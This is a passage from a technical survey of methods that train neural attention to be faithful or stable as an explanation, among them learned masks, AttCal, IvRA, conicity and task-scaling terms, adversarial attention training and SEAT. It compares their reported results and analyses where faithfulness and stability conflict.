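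Lu and colleagues tried three ways of merging the raised weights with the original ones:

- **Fixed sum.** The model adds a tenth of the raised weights to the original ones and applies a softmax, $\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_t + 0.1\,\alpha^c_t)$.
- **Annealing.** The model uses $\gamma\alpha_t + (1-\gamma)\alpha^c_t$ with $\gamma = e^{-s/100000}$ at training step $s$. The mask network has little influence while it is still poorly trained. By step 150,000, where most of the training runs ended, the original weights count for 22%.
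- **Gate.** The same mixture, but a small learned layer chooses the proportion at each step from the query $q_t$.

The formula for the fixed sum applies a softmax to numbers that are already weights, which flattens them. In the example, the largest weight would drop from 0.70 to about 0.4. That may be why this method helped least.

The translation model trains at the same time as the mask network, using ordinary cross-entropy with the merged weights. The mask network also runs during translation, so its roughly 6 million parameters are a permanent part of the model.

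### What the translations gained

The table gives BLEU scores for four of the eight tasks.

| Task | Training pairs | Ordinary Transformer | Fixed sum | Annealing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 4.54 million | 27.37 | 27.38 | 28.1 | 27.75 |
| Chinese-English (average of four test sets) | 2.09 million | 48.24 | 48.44 | 48.74 | 49.00 |
| Finnish-English | 2.63 million | 26.07 | 26.2 | 26.39 | 26.67 |
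| English-Romanian | 0.61 million | 22.56 | 23.1 | 23.27 | 24.00 |

The best method gained 0.73 BLEU on English-German and 0.76 on Chinese-English. The largest gain was 1.44, on English-Romanian, which has the least training data. Lu and colleagues think that a model with little data has more trouble learning which inputs matter.

The English-German figure somewhat overstates the gain, because it comes from annealing, while the gate was best on the other three tasks in the table. A developer has to choose between the two methods before seeing the test scores. On the Chinese-English validation data, the gate scored 49.52, the ordinary model 48.56 and annealing 48.22. A developer who chose the gate on that basis would have gained 0.38 on English-German. Miao and colleagues gained 1.36 on an English-German task of the same size with losses that don't use attention weights.

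The method is also sensitive to $\beta$. Validation BLEU on Chinese-English peaked at 49.52 with $\beta = 0.030$. It was about 47.7 at both 0.020 and 0.045, lower than the ordinary model's score.

To check whether the masks find the words that matter, Lu and colleagues measured the masks' rank correlation with gradients. The masks did better than the ordinary attention weights in every decoder layer, scoring about 0.22 compared with about 0.17. Both figures are low, though, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect standard. They also don't report the correlation for the merged attention weights, the ones a reader would see in a heatmap.

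The mask network changed attention weights most when they were spread over many words. In the sixth layer of the Chinese-English model, the average change (Jensen-Shannon divergence) was 0.0084 where the entropy of the weights was below 0.8 and 0.0324 where it was above 3.2. Lu and colleagues infer that the weights need the most correction when they don't clearly favor any word. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, since multiplying a weight of 99% by 2.7 and rescaling hardly changes the distribution.

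In one of their examples, the ordinary Transformer translated a Chinese headline as "heavy snow in countryside caused many deaths" and stopped before the last part, about disrupted traffic. After "deaths", most of its attention was on the end-of-sentence token. With the mask network, attention moved to the words for "traffic" and "interruption", and the model translated them. This is more encouraging than the German-English endings that Moradi and colleagues studied, where the attention weights hardly affected the decision to stop. But it is only one sentence, and the mask network changed how the whole model was trained, so the shift in attention may not have restored the missing words.

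### Why this is not a faithfulness objective

The method of Lu and colleagues moves attention to the important inputs, but it does not penalise the translation model when its output stays the same after the attention weights change. The outputs under altered weights appear only in the mask network's loss, which trains only that network.

Suppose the model writes "century" purely because "for the last" came before it. Changing the attention weights would then not make the prediction worse, so the mask network would find nothing important in the source sentence, and the prediction would still not depend on the attention weights. The loss of Moradi and colleagues targets this case by changing the decoder so that the output follows the weights, whereas Lu and colleagues change the weights to follow what the output already depends on.

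Lu and colleagues did not run stress tests or report anything like $F(M)$, so we don't know whether their models depend on attention more than ordinary ones do. But their masks alter all 48 sets of weights in the same pass, which suggests a way to test a Transformer. A tester could remove the largest weight in every head at once, or choose one source position and remove it from every head. The second test is closer to what heatmap readers want to know, which is whether a particular word was necessary. The two tests would give different scores, so researchers should say which one they used.

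### Language models and deleted words

Liu (2025, revised in 2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, also trains attention to follow importance, but for text classifiers and by deleting words from the text. The method, AttCal, treats the attention weights as probabilities and draws a few words to delete, so that heavily weighted words are the likeliest to go. It then measures how far the deletion moves $F(x)$, a vector that summarises the text for the classification task. If the vector moves a long way, training increases the attention on the deleted words. The reward for a text $x$ and its shortened version $x'$ is

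$$R = \lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert_2 - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \ell(x') - \ell(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss. The second term is there to stop the method from favouring deletions that badly damage the classification. It seems to work against the first, since deleting a decisive word will usually both move the vector and raise the loss.

The method trains only the network's attention parameters, which make up 3.2% of the parameters in RoBERTa-base, a medium-sized Transformer language model, and freezes the rest. Liu tested it on seven language models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, used as classifiers. Accuracy on AG News rose from 74.1% to 86.7% for Llama3-8B and from 83.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 87.2% to 87.7% for ChatGLM4-9B. The paper's headline gain of 15.8% for Llama3-8B doesn't match its results, where that model's largest gain is 12.6 percentage points.

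An ablation, which switches off parts of a method to see which of them matter, gave these results for RoBERTa-base:

| Variant | AG News accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions, no attention training | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| Random deletions | 82.9% | 85.9% |
| Deletions guided by attention, attention frozen | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| Full method | 84.8% | 87.0% |

Deleting words alone has almost no effect, so the gain comes from training the attention parameters. The ablation can't show that the reward causes this gain, because no variant trains the same parameters with an ordinary classification loss. The ablation's scores also conflict with another comparison in the paper, where RoBERTa-base reaches 91.87% on AG News without the method and 92.12% with it.

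How AttCal combines the heads matters more than the gain itself. It weights concentrated heads more heavily than diffuse ones. When Liu used a plain average instead, accuracy on AG News fell from 84.8% to 80.1%, lower than without AttCal.

After training, the attention weights identified influential words better. Masking the three words with the largest weights reduced the similarity between the original and the masked text by 25.8% on average, compared with 13.3% for ordinary attention. With only the top 5% of words left, the classifier was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for ordinary attention. These tests are close to what the reward trains for, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that it generalises.

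Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, come closer to a faithfulness objective. They learn how much each head and each layer should count, and use these proportions to combine all the attention weights into a single score for each word. One of their loss terms then removes the highest-scoring words, $t$, from the text and penalises the model if it is still confident in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

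$$L_{comp} = \kappa + \max\big(-\kappa,\; \log p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus t) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)\big)$$

This is nearly the same quantity as in the translation loss, which for a correctly predicted token also reduces to the logarithm of the altered probability over the original one. But Moradi and colleagues stop pushing the probability down when it reaches 8.2%, while $\kappa$ sets the limit at a certain fraction of the original probability. With $\kappa = 2.5$, a token that started at 0.3 would have to fall to about 0.025. A second loss term trains the model to give the same answer from the top-scoring words alone.

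Xie and colleagues trained Electra, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b in this way. The main results are for Electra, a Transformer comparable to BERT. The researchers measured the average drop in the answer's probability when the top words are removed, over several cut-offs. On IMDB reviews the drop was 0.323, compared with 0.115 for a plain average of the attention weights and 0.148 for integrated gradients, a post-hoc method. On SNLI sentence pairs the drops were 0.427, 0.099 and 0.175 respectively. The standard errors are large (0.08 for the 0.323), and the training optimises almost exactly what the test measures.

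Both methods avoid the problem of the 48 sets of weights by deleting the word itself, which removes it from every head and layer at once. This shows whether the highlighted words matter to the answer, which is what many users want to know, but it does not show that the model used them through its attention weights. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published attempt to train a large language model so that its text changes when its attention weights are altered.

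### Making the encoder states different

Recurrent classifiers have only one set of weights, so the obstacle there is a different one. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced it to encoder states that are too much alike, so that different weights produce nearly the same context vector. They measured the likeness with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states:

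$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\Big)$$

A conicity of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. Across 14 datasets and tasks, the states of an ordinary LSTM had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly directed vectors in the same space.

To reduce conicity, Mohankumar and colleagues add $\lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(H)$ to the training loss, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. This term reduced conicity by 71 to 93%. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the predictions much more than before, and removing fewer top-ranked states was enough to change the classifier's decision. Mohankumar and colleagues also built a stricter version, in which the LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the average direction of the earlier states.

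Accuracy mostly held up. It fell from 89.49% to 88.54% on IMDB and from 81.79% to 79.95% on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. The largest drop was on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.07% to 58.19%. On the two film-review sets, the new model did about as well as a simple network that encodes each word without its neighbours (88.29% and 80.05%), so the loss term seems to have removed most of what the LSTM gained from reading words in context. Context remained useful on harder tasks. The new model answered every question correctly in one set of simple reasoning questions, while the simple network got 42% right.

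The new weights also looked better to people. On Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, and the loss term reduced this to 3.1%. Annotators who compared pairs of heatmaps preferred the new model's in 62 to 99% of cases, depending on the task. These results are evidence of plausibility, while the evidence on faithfulness comes from the shuffling and removal tests.

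Tutek and Šnajder had a similar diagnosis, that each state says too little about its own word. Their first loss term keeps the state $h_i$ close to the vector $e_i$ that represents the word itself:

$$L_{tying} = \frac{\delta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert_2^2$$

The second also trains the encoder to predict hidden words, a random 15% of the text, from the rest. The table shows each classifier's F1 score and, in brackets, how many points it lost when the researchers shuffled its attention weights.

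| Dataset | Ordinary model | Tying term | Hidden-word task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |

With the tying term, the output depends about three times as much on the attention weights, and F1 falls by about one point. On AG News, the average probability that a single state gives the predicted category falls from 0.887 to 0.615, so most states no longer contain the answer by themselves.

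Output depended less on the attention weights in models with more layers. An ordinary model with three recurrent layers lost only 0.1 points on AG News when its weights were put in the wrong places. With the tying term, replacing the weights with equal ones lowered the IMDB score by 56.2 points in a one-layer model but by 7.6 in a three-layer one. The hidden-word task gave erratic results in deeper models, and Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments far from conclusive. They also say their methods are "by no means foolproof".

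Neither loss is likely to be enough for translation. In these classifiers, the context vector is the only input to the output layer, so the output has to change when different weights produce different context vectors. A translation decoder could still predict "century" from the preceding English words, even if the context vector were very different. Training could combine the two approaches, with one term to keep the encoder states distinct and a faithfulness term to make the decoder use them.

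### A learned score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the model and left the loss alone. Their method, task-scaling, multiplies each word's contribution to the context vector by a score $s_{x_i}$ that depends only on the word and not on its context:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} h_i$$

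In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's vector by that number and adds up the entries of the result to get the score. A word such as "awful" can then have a large effect in every review, whatever the encoder has mixed into its state.

They tested three versions with five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT, on five classification datasets. F1 scores stayed close to those of the ordinary models. To test the explanations, they deleted the top-ranked word and counted how often the predicted category changed. When they ranked words by attention weights alone, the simplest version did worse than ordinary attention. The category changed in 7.3% of cases instead of 8.4% with one common form of attention, and in 4.3% instead of 5.4% with another. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, task-scaling raised the rate from 11.7%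 to 14.0% and from 8.2% to 11.8%.

This is because the effective weight of a word is now $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, and a heatmap of $\alpha_i$ shows only the first factor. The gradient of the output with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the second factor, $s_{x_i}$. A developer who uses task-scaling should therefore display gradient-weighted attention rather than the raw weights.

With that ranking, the method needed to delete about half as many words to change the category, 17% of the text instead of 32% with the first form of attention and 21% instead of 41% with the second. With BERT, the share fell from 52% to 29%. Chrysostomou and Aletras explained only a single attention layer that they added on top of BERT, not the many heads inside it. They left translation and other text-generation tasks to future work.

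### Attention supervised by human-marked words

The oldest and most direct way to improve a heatmap is to show the model a better one. Annotators mark the words that justify each label, and an extra loss term penalises attention weights that differ from the marks:

$$L = L_{task}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\, L_{att}(\alpha, a)$$

Here $a$ is the human marking. The second term contains the attention weights and $a$, but not the output. A model could reproduce the marking perfectly and still ignore its context vector, so the term can't make the output depend on attention. The entropy penalty that Moradi and colleagues tested has the same limitation, and it barely changed their faithfulness scores.

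In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for plausibility. They trained LSTM classifiers on social media posts, restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences, and compared supervising attention with human-marked words against two methods that need no human marks, an entropy penalty and an automatic rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. The human marks made attention more plausible on all three datasets but lowered the F1 score on the sentence pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, because annotators often did not mark words that the two sentences shared. The entropy penalty risked narrowing attention too much. At a weight of 0.06, attention for one pair about children on a rug had shrunk to the words "with" and "rug". With every method, adding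 recurrent layers made plausible attention harder to obtain. In preliminary tests on models like BERT, the researchers found little hope that any single layer or head would provide a plausible explanation.

Other studies use human annotations to improve accuracy. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found 27 improvements, but only 10 of them, five for BERT, held up when the researchers estimated the uncertainty from three runs of each model. In the most striking case, BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics missing from the training data and by 1% on familiar topics.

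Even where accuracy improves, the marked words may not be the reason. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to attend to randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. This often helped as much as training with the human marks. They suspect that the extra term mainly adds noise that prevents overfitting. They also used SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates each word's contribution by leaving words out in many combinations. The attention patterns had changed, but the SHAP explanations had not changed to match, so the models were probably still relying on much the same words.

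The human marks did have one advantage over random words, which was that they made the models less sensitive to a strong false clue. The researchers planted this clue in film reviews by ending the sentences of positive reviews with exclamation marks and those of negative ones with question marks. Supervision can therefore influence what a model uses, at least where there is an obvious wrong cue to avoid, but the supervision term doesn't guarantee this. Researchers also disagree on which of BERT's heads and layers to supervise. Some choose the last layer, some a few heads in each layer, and some all of them.

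### The methods side by side

The table compares these methods with the faithfulness loss. It omits the adversarial training of attention in *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), which belongs with the stability objectives because it trains a model to withstand small disturbances of its attention weights.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Tested on | Does the loss penalise an unchanged output? |
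|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness loss (Moradi and colleagues) | How the decoder uses the context vector | Three extra passes through the output layer | LSTM translation models | Yes, when the weights change |
| Learned masks (Lu and colleagues) | Attention weights, in every head | A mask network, also during translation | Transformer translation models | No |
| AttCal (Liu) | Attention parameters | Labelled texts and repeated runs with words deleted | RoBERTa and seven larger language models, as classifiers | No |
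| IvRA (Xie and colleagues) | The combined attention of all heads and layers | Extra runs with words deleted | Electra, GPT-2, Llama-2-7b | Yes, when words are deleted |
| Conicity term (Mohankumar and colleagues) | Encoder states | One extra loss term | LSTM classifiers and question answering | No |
| Word-level terms (Tutek and Šnajder) | Encoder states | One extra loss term | LSTM classifiers | No |
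| Task-scaling (Chrysostomou and Aletras) | Each word's share of the context vector | A learned score per word, and gradients for the explanation | Classifiers with five encoders, including BERT | No |
| Human-marked words (Nguyen and colleagues; Herrewijnen and colleagues) | Attention weights | Human annotation of the training texts | LSTM classifiers, BERT, DeBERTa | No |

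## Penalising output changes under small perturbations

A stability objective, unlike the faithfulness objective, raises the loss when a small change to the attention weights changes the output. Researchers who use such objectives also describe the resulting attention as more faithful or more interpretable, because an explanation that changes with noise is unreliable. If a synonym or a new random seed produces a different heatmap, a reader can't tell which parts of it come from the text.

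In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinary sentiment classifier that gave "This film is just plain horrible" a 99.9% probability of being negative. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed its attention weights and flipped its prediction to positive, with a probability of 59.2%. Newer models still vary with the random seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models many times and matched each attention head with its closest counterpart in the other runs. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, a standard setting that keeps parameters small, made the heads considerably more alike across runs.

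### Adversarial training on the attention scores

Adversarial training shows a model inputs that an algorithm has altered to mislead it as much as possible, and trains it to answer correctly anyway. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, the researchers left the words alone and altered the attention scores before the softmax. Let $\tilde a$ be the scores for a text, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the cross-entropy. The worst perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ is

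$$r_{AT} = \underset{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon}{\mathrm{argmax}} \; L(\tilde a + r, y)$$

Finding it exactly would be expensive. Close to the current scores, however, the loss is almost linear, $L(\tilde a + r) \approx L(\tilde a) + g \cdot r$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Among all perturbations of the same length, the one that points along $g$ raises this sum the most, so one gradient calculation is enough:

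$$r_{AT} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

If $g$ is (−3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 1, the perturbation is (−0.6, 0.8). The model then trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under the perturbed scores, with $\lambda = 1$:

$$L(\tilde a, y) + \lambda \, L(\tilde a + r_{AT}, y)$$

For a correctly predicted word, the added term is $-\log p$ under the altered attention. The faithfulness term of Moradi and colleagues is $+\log p$, so the two terms differ only in sign and in how each method alters the weights.

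The perturbations were not always small. Attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) on two words correspond to scores about 2.2 apart, and a perturbation of length 1.6 is enough to give the second word the larger weight. The researchers tried values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 30 and found that accuracy hardly depended on it. A plausible reason is that the model can learn larger scores, since the same perturbation hardly alters the weights when the scores are tens of units apart. Larger gaps between scores would also make attention sharper, and the published heatmaps do show it concentrated on a few words.

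An "interpretable" variant builds the perturbation from differences between words. For word $t$, it collects the differences between its score and every other score in the text and rescales them to a vector $\tilde d_t$ of length 1:

$$d_t = (\tilde a_t - \tilde a_k)_{k=1}^{m}, \qquad \tilde d_t = \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert_2}, \qquad r_t = \beta_t \cdot \tilde d_t$$

One gradient step then finds the coefficients $\beta_t$ that do the most damage. Because of the rescaling, a text whose scores are nearly equal gets as strong a perturbation as one whose scores differ clearly. The researchers expect this to push the model to separate the scores.

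### Results on ten datasets

The table compares the interpretable variant with ordinary training and with random noise added to the attention, all using Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier. Performance is F1 or accuracy in per cent, depending on the task. The correlation is between attention weights and gradients.

| Dataset | Performance: ordinary | Random noise | Interpretable variant | Correlation: ordinary | Random noise | Interpretable variant |
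|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 | 81.90 | 82.20 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| IMDB | 88.77 | 89.79 | 90.21 | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.05 | 96.09 | 96.58 | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| AG News | 95.27 | 96.08 | 96.19 | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.891 |
| CNN questions | 64.95 | 65.78 | 66.17 | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.784 |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.821 |
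| bAbI, two facts | 45.10 | 80.60 | 85.40 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.710 |
| bAbI, three facts | 52.00 | 55.35 | 57.10 | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.589 |
| SNLI | 78.64 | 79.23 | 79.32 | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.818 |
| MultiNLI | 60.26 | 60.97 | 61.34 | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.668 |

Random noise alone produces about two thirds or more of the performance gain on every dataset, so most of the improvement comes from disturbing attention at all, as DropAttention does, rather than from finding the worst disturbance. However, noise lowered the correlations on eight of the ten datasets, while the interpretable variant raised them on all ten. This is the main evidence for calling the method interpretable, but it is limited. Gradients describe the model's response to tiny changes, and the study did not test whether a large change to the weights would change the answer. The study also left translation and Transformers to future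 work.

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the correct label with the model's own prediction. Their added loss is the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the perturbation:

$$L_{VAT} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde a) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde a + r_{VAT})\big)$$

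This is strictly a stability objective, since it penalises any change in the output, whether or not the original output was right. It needs no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled text. In code, the search for $r_{VAT}$ has to start from a small random perturbation. At zero perturbation the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and doesn't show which direction to search in.

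With about seven times as many unlabelled as labelled sentences, the interpretable form of this method reached an F1 of 83.22 on SST. The same kind of training with perturbed word vectors reached 83.07, so the extra text probably accounts for most of the gain. Perturbing attention has a clearer advantage in the correlation with gradients, at 0.901 against 0.781. The ordinary SST model has a correlation of 0.852 in this paper but 0.652 in the earlier one, although both report the same F1 of 79.27. The higher figure equals the earlier paper's result for basic adversarial training, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, basic adversarial training did not improve the correlation on SST, and the interpretable variant raised it only to 0.876.

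### SEAT

Hu and colleagues object that adversarial training doesn't keep the new attention close to the original, which might reduce both accuracy and explanatory value. Their method, "stable and explainable attention", replaces a trained model's attention weights $\alpha$ with new weights $\tilde\alpha$ that must meet three conditions. Here $y(\cdot)$ is the model's output for given attention weights.

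- **Closeness of prediction.** The output $y(\tilde\alpha)$ stays close to $y(\alpha)$.
- **Similarity of explanation.** The $k$ words with the largest weights are mostly the same under $\tilde\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
- **Stability.** The output $y(\tilde\alpha + \delta)$ stays close to $y(\tilde\alpha)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $R$.

The training objective has one term for each condition:

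$$\min_{\tilde\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\alpha)\big) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le R} D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\tilde\alpha+\delta)\big) + \lambda_2 \, L_{top}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) \Big]$$

$D$ is a binary cross-entropy, and the settings are $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 1000$ and $k = 7$. Counting the shared top words gives no useful gradient, for the same reason that $F(M)$ doesn't, so $L_{top}$ measures how much the two sets of weights differ on the top words of each.

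The maximum inside the formula makes this a min-max problem. At each training step, an inner loop searches for the $\delta$ that changes the output most. It repeatedly moves $\delta$ a little in the direction that increases this change fastest, shortening $\delta$ to length $R$ whenever it becomes longer. Training then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates $\tilde\alpha$ to reduce the change. As with the virtual method, $\delta$ must not start at zero. The printed SEAT algorithm has minus signs in front of the stability and top-word gradients, which would make the output less stable, so implementations should follow the formula above instead.

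Unlike adversarial training, SEAT perturbs the attention weights themselves. Its definition does not require the perturbed weights to sum to one or stay positive, so some perturbations also change the length of the context vector. Rescaling solves this problem in ZeroOutMax.

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on four text-classification datasets with a simple recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. F1 changed by between −0.008 and +0.058 compared with ordinary attention, so SEAT caused little or no loss of accuracy. However, they used the test score to decide when to stop training, which inflates the results somewhat. Attention also varied less between random seeds, but that would follow automatically if every run took its target weights from the same ordinary model.

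In the most informative experiment, the researchers switched the terms of the loss on and off. The table shows, for SST, how far the output moved when they added a little noise to the word vectors and how much the model's confidence dropped when they deleted the words with the largest attention weights.

| Terms in the loss | Recurrent: change under noise | Recurrent: drop after deletion | LSTM: change under noise | LSTM: drop after deletion | BERT: change under noise | BERT: drop after deletion |
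|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary attention) | 21.46 | 5.744 | 20.40 | 5.182 | 2.617 | 0.003 |
| Stability | 1.97 | 5.280 | 1.21 | 2.219 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Top words | 3.00 | 5.944 | 1.75 | 5.167 | 0.157 | 0.210 |
| Both | 1.28 | 6.016 | 1.10 | 5.435 | 0.028 | 0.497 |

Many of these numbers exceed 1, which the paper's formulas for both measures don't allow, so they are only useful for comparisons within a column. The stability term cut the change under noise by more than 90% in each model, but on its own it also reduced the effect of deleting the top words in all three. Hu and colleagues conclude that more stable attention gives a more faithful explanation, but their ablation results for the stability term alone suggest the opposite. The improvement over ordinary attention appears only when the top-word term is also included.

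Their tests of the earlier adversarial methods show a similar pattern. In the simple recurrent network on SST, basic adversarial training reduced the change under noise from 19.57 to 2.39, but it also reduced the effect of deletion from 5.744 to 3.118. F1 fell from 0.811 to 0.782, whereas the original study found a gain of more than two points.

The top-word term relies on the ordinary weights already being a good explanation. If a model's largest weight was on "sto" but the output didn't need "sto", SEAT will still keep the largest weight there.

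### Vision and graph models

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same idea to images. It defines a Transformer as faithful if small changes to the image leave both its most important patches and its prediction mostly the same. The method adds random noise to an image, removes it with a separate denoising model and passes the result to an unchanged Transformer. When an attacker slightly altered ImageNet pictures, the best existing heatmap method correctly marked 73% of pixels as object or background without the denoising step and 76% with it.

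Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated part of the work and confirmed the trend, with a rise from 73% to 77%. They could not verify two of the theorems as stated and published revised versions. They object mainly to the name, and would call such a model a robust Transformer because the definition contains only robustness conditions. The heatmap scores support this objection, because they compare the heatmap with a human outline of the object, which tests plausibility. In some cases the method increased the running time more than tenfold.

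In graph networks, attention weights determine how much each neighbouring node contributes to a node's representation. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) add a fourth term to the SEAT loss to keep the most important neighbours the same under perturbation. After they added some edges and nodes to a graph of Amazon products, the F1 of an ordinary attention network fell from 0.82 to 0.24, while the F1 with their method fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. A model can also have stable outputs and still predict poorly. Layer normalisation, a simple alternative, gave the most stable outputs on that graph, but its F1 was only 0.44 both before and after the change.

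Their evaluation comes closest to testing both demands. They removed the edges with the largest weights, which should reduce accuracy, and separately the edges with the smallest, which should not. Only their method passed both checks with every network they tried, on both intact and altered graphs.

*Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping* (Chung and Laletin, 2026) cleans up a vision Transformer's attention heatmap without retraining. The method calculates which attention scores the model produces on random pixels and sets to zero the real scores that don't stand out from them. This removes noise from the heatmap but doesn't change the model or how much its output depends on its attention.

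### When the two demands agree and when they collide

Suppose a classifier reads two words with attention weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The first word raises the output score by $4\alpha_1$ and the second lowers it by $4\alpha_2$. If $g = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$, the score is $4g$ and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-4g})$. A faithfulness test swaps the two weights, and a stability test moves 0.05 of weight from the first word to the second.

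| Weights | Original probability | After the swap | After moving 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

With weights of (0.90, 0.10), the model meets both demands, since the swap reverses its prediction and the small shift has little effect. With (0.52, 0.48), the small shift also reverses the prediction, and it has a larger effect than the swap, which moves only 0.04 of weight. No training method could make this model change its answer after the swap and keep it after the shift.

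The general condition follows from the gap. Moving an amount $m$ from the first word to the second lowers one weight by $m$ and raises the other by $m$, so the gap becomes $g - 2m$. The prediction survives as long as this is positive:

$$m < \frac{g}{2}$$

A gap of 0.8 allows shifts of up to 0.4, and a gap of 0.04 allows shifts of only up to 0.02. SEAT measures a perturbation by its length. If we use Euclidean length, a shift of $m$ has length $\sqrt{2}\,m$, so for a gap of $g$, $R$ can be at most $g/\sqrt{2}$.

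Training harder on faithfulness doesn't remove the conflict. The loss of Moradi and colleagues lowers the original word's probability to 8.2%. For swapping weights of (0.52, 0.48) to have this effect, each word would have to push the score by about 60 instead of 4. Moving 0.05 of weight from one word to the other would then lower the probability from 92% to 3%. With weights of (0.90, 0.10), a push of about 3 is enough, and the same shift lowers the probability only to 89%.

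The two-word case is special because the words pull in opposite directions. More generally, let $e_i$ be how strongly the encoder state at position $i$ favours the chosen word over some alternative, and $b$ how strongly the decoder's own state does. The chosen word wins if

$$z = b + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i > 0$$

Moving an amount $m$ from position $i$ to position $j$ changes $z$ by $m(e_j - e_i)$. The choice is therefore certain to survive every such shift if

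$$m < \frac{z}{e_{max} - e_{min}}$$

where $e_{max}$ and $e_{min}$ are the largest and smallest of the $e_i$. In the two-word example $z$ is $4g$ and the denominator is 8, which gives $g/2$ again. To change under ZeroOutMax, the choice must lose to at least one alternative once position $k$, which had the largest weight, is gone:

$$b + \frac{1}{1-\alpha_k}\sum_{i \ne k} \alpha_i e_i < 0$$

A word meets both demands when it wins comfortably and owes its win to the position with the largest weight.

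If "sto" and "let" both support "century", moving weight between them doesn't change the output, so the gap between their weights can be tiny without any danger. But the output may also stay the same under the stress tests. If $b$ is large because the decoder has guessed "century" from the English, the output is stable whatever happens to attention. Training can therefore reach a low stability loss by making the $e_i$ alike or $b$ large, and both weaken the dependence that a faithfulness objective is meant to create. This is a likely reason why the stability term alone weakened the effect of deletions in the SEAT experiment.

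The vision work has a matching condition on the output. Hu and colleagues show that a prediction can't change as long as the perturbed probabilities stay within a certain distance of the original ones. This limit depends on the gap between the two most likely classes. With two classes and a common distance measure, the Rényi divergence of order 2, the limit is $-\log(4p_1p_2)$, which is 1.89 for probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 but 0.006 for 0.54 and 0.46. Kurek and colleagues' corrected version requires the distance to be strictly below the limit.

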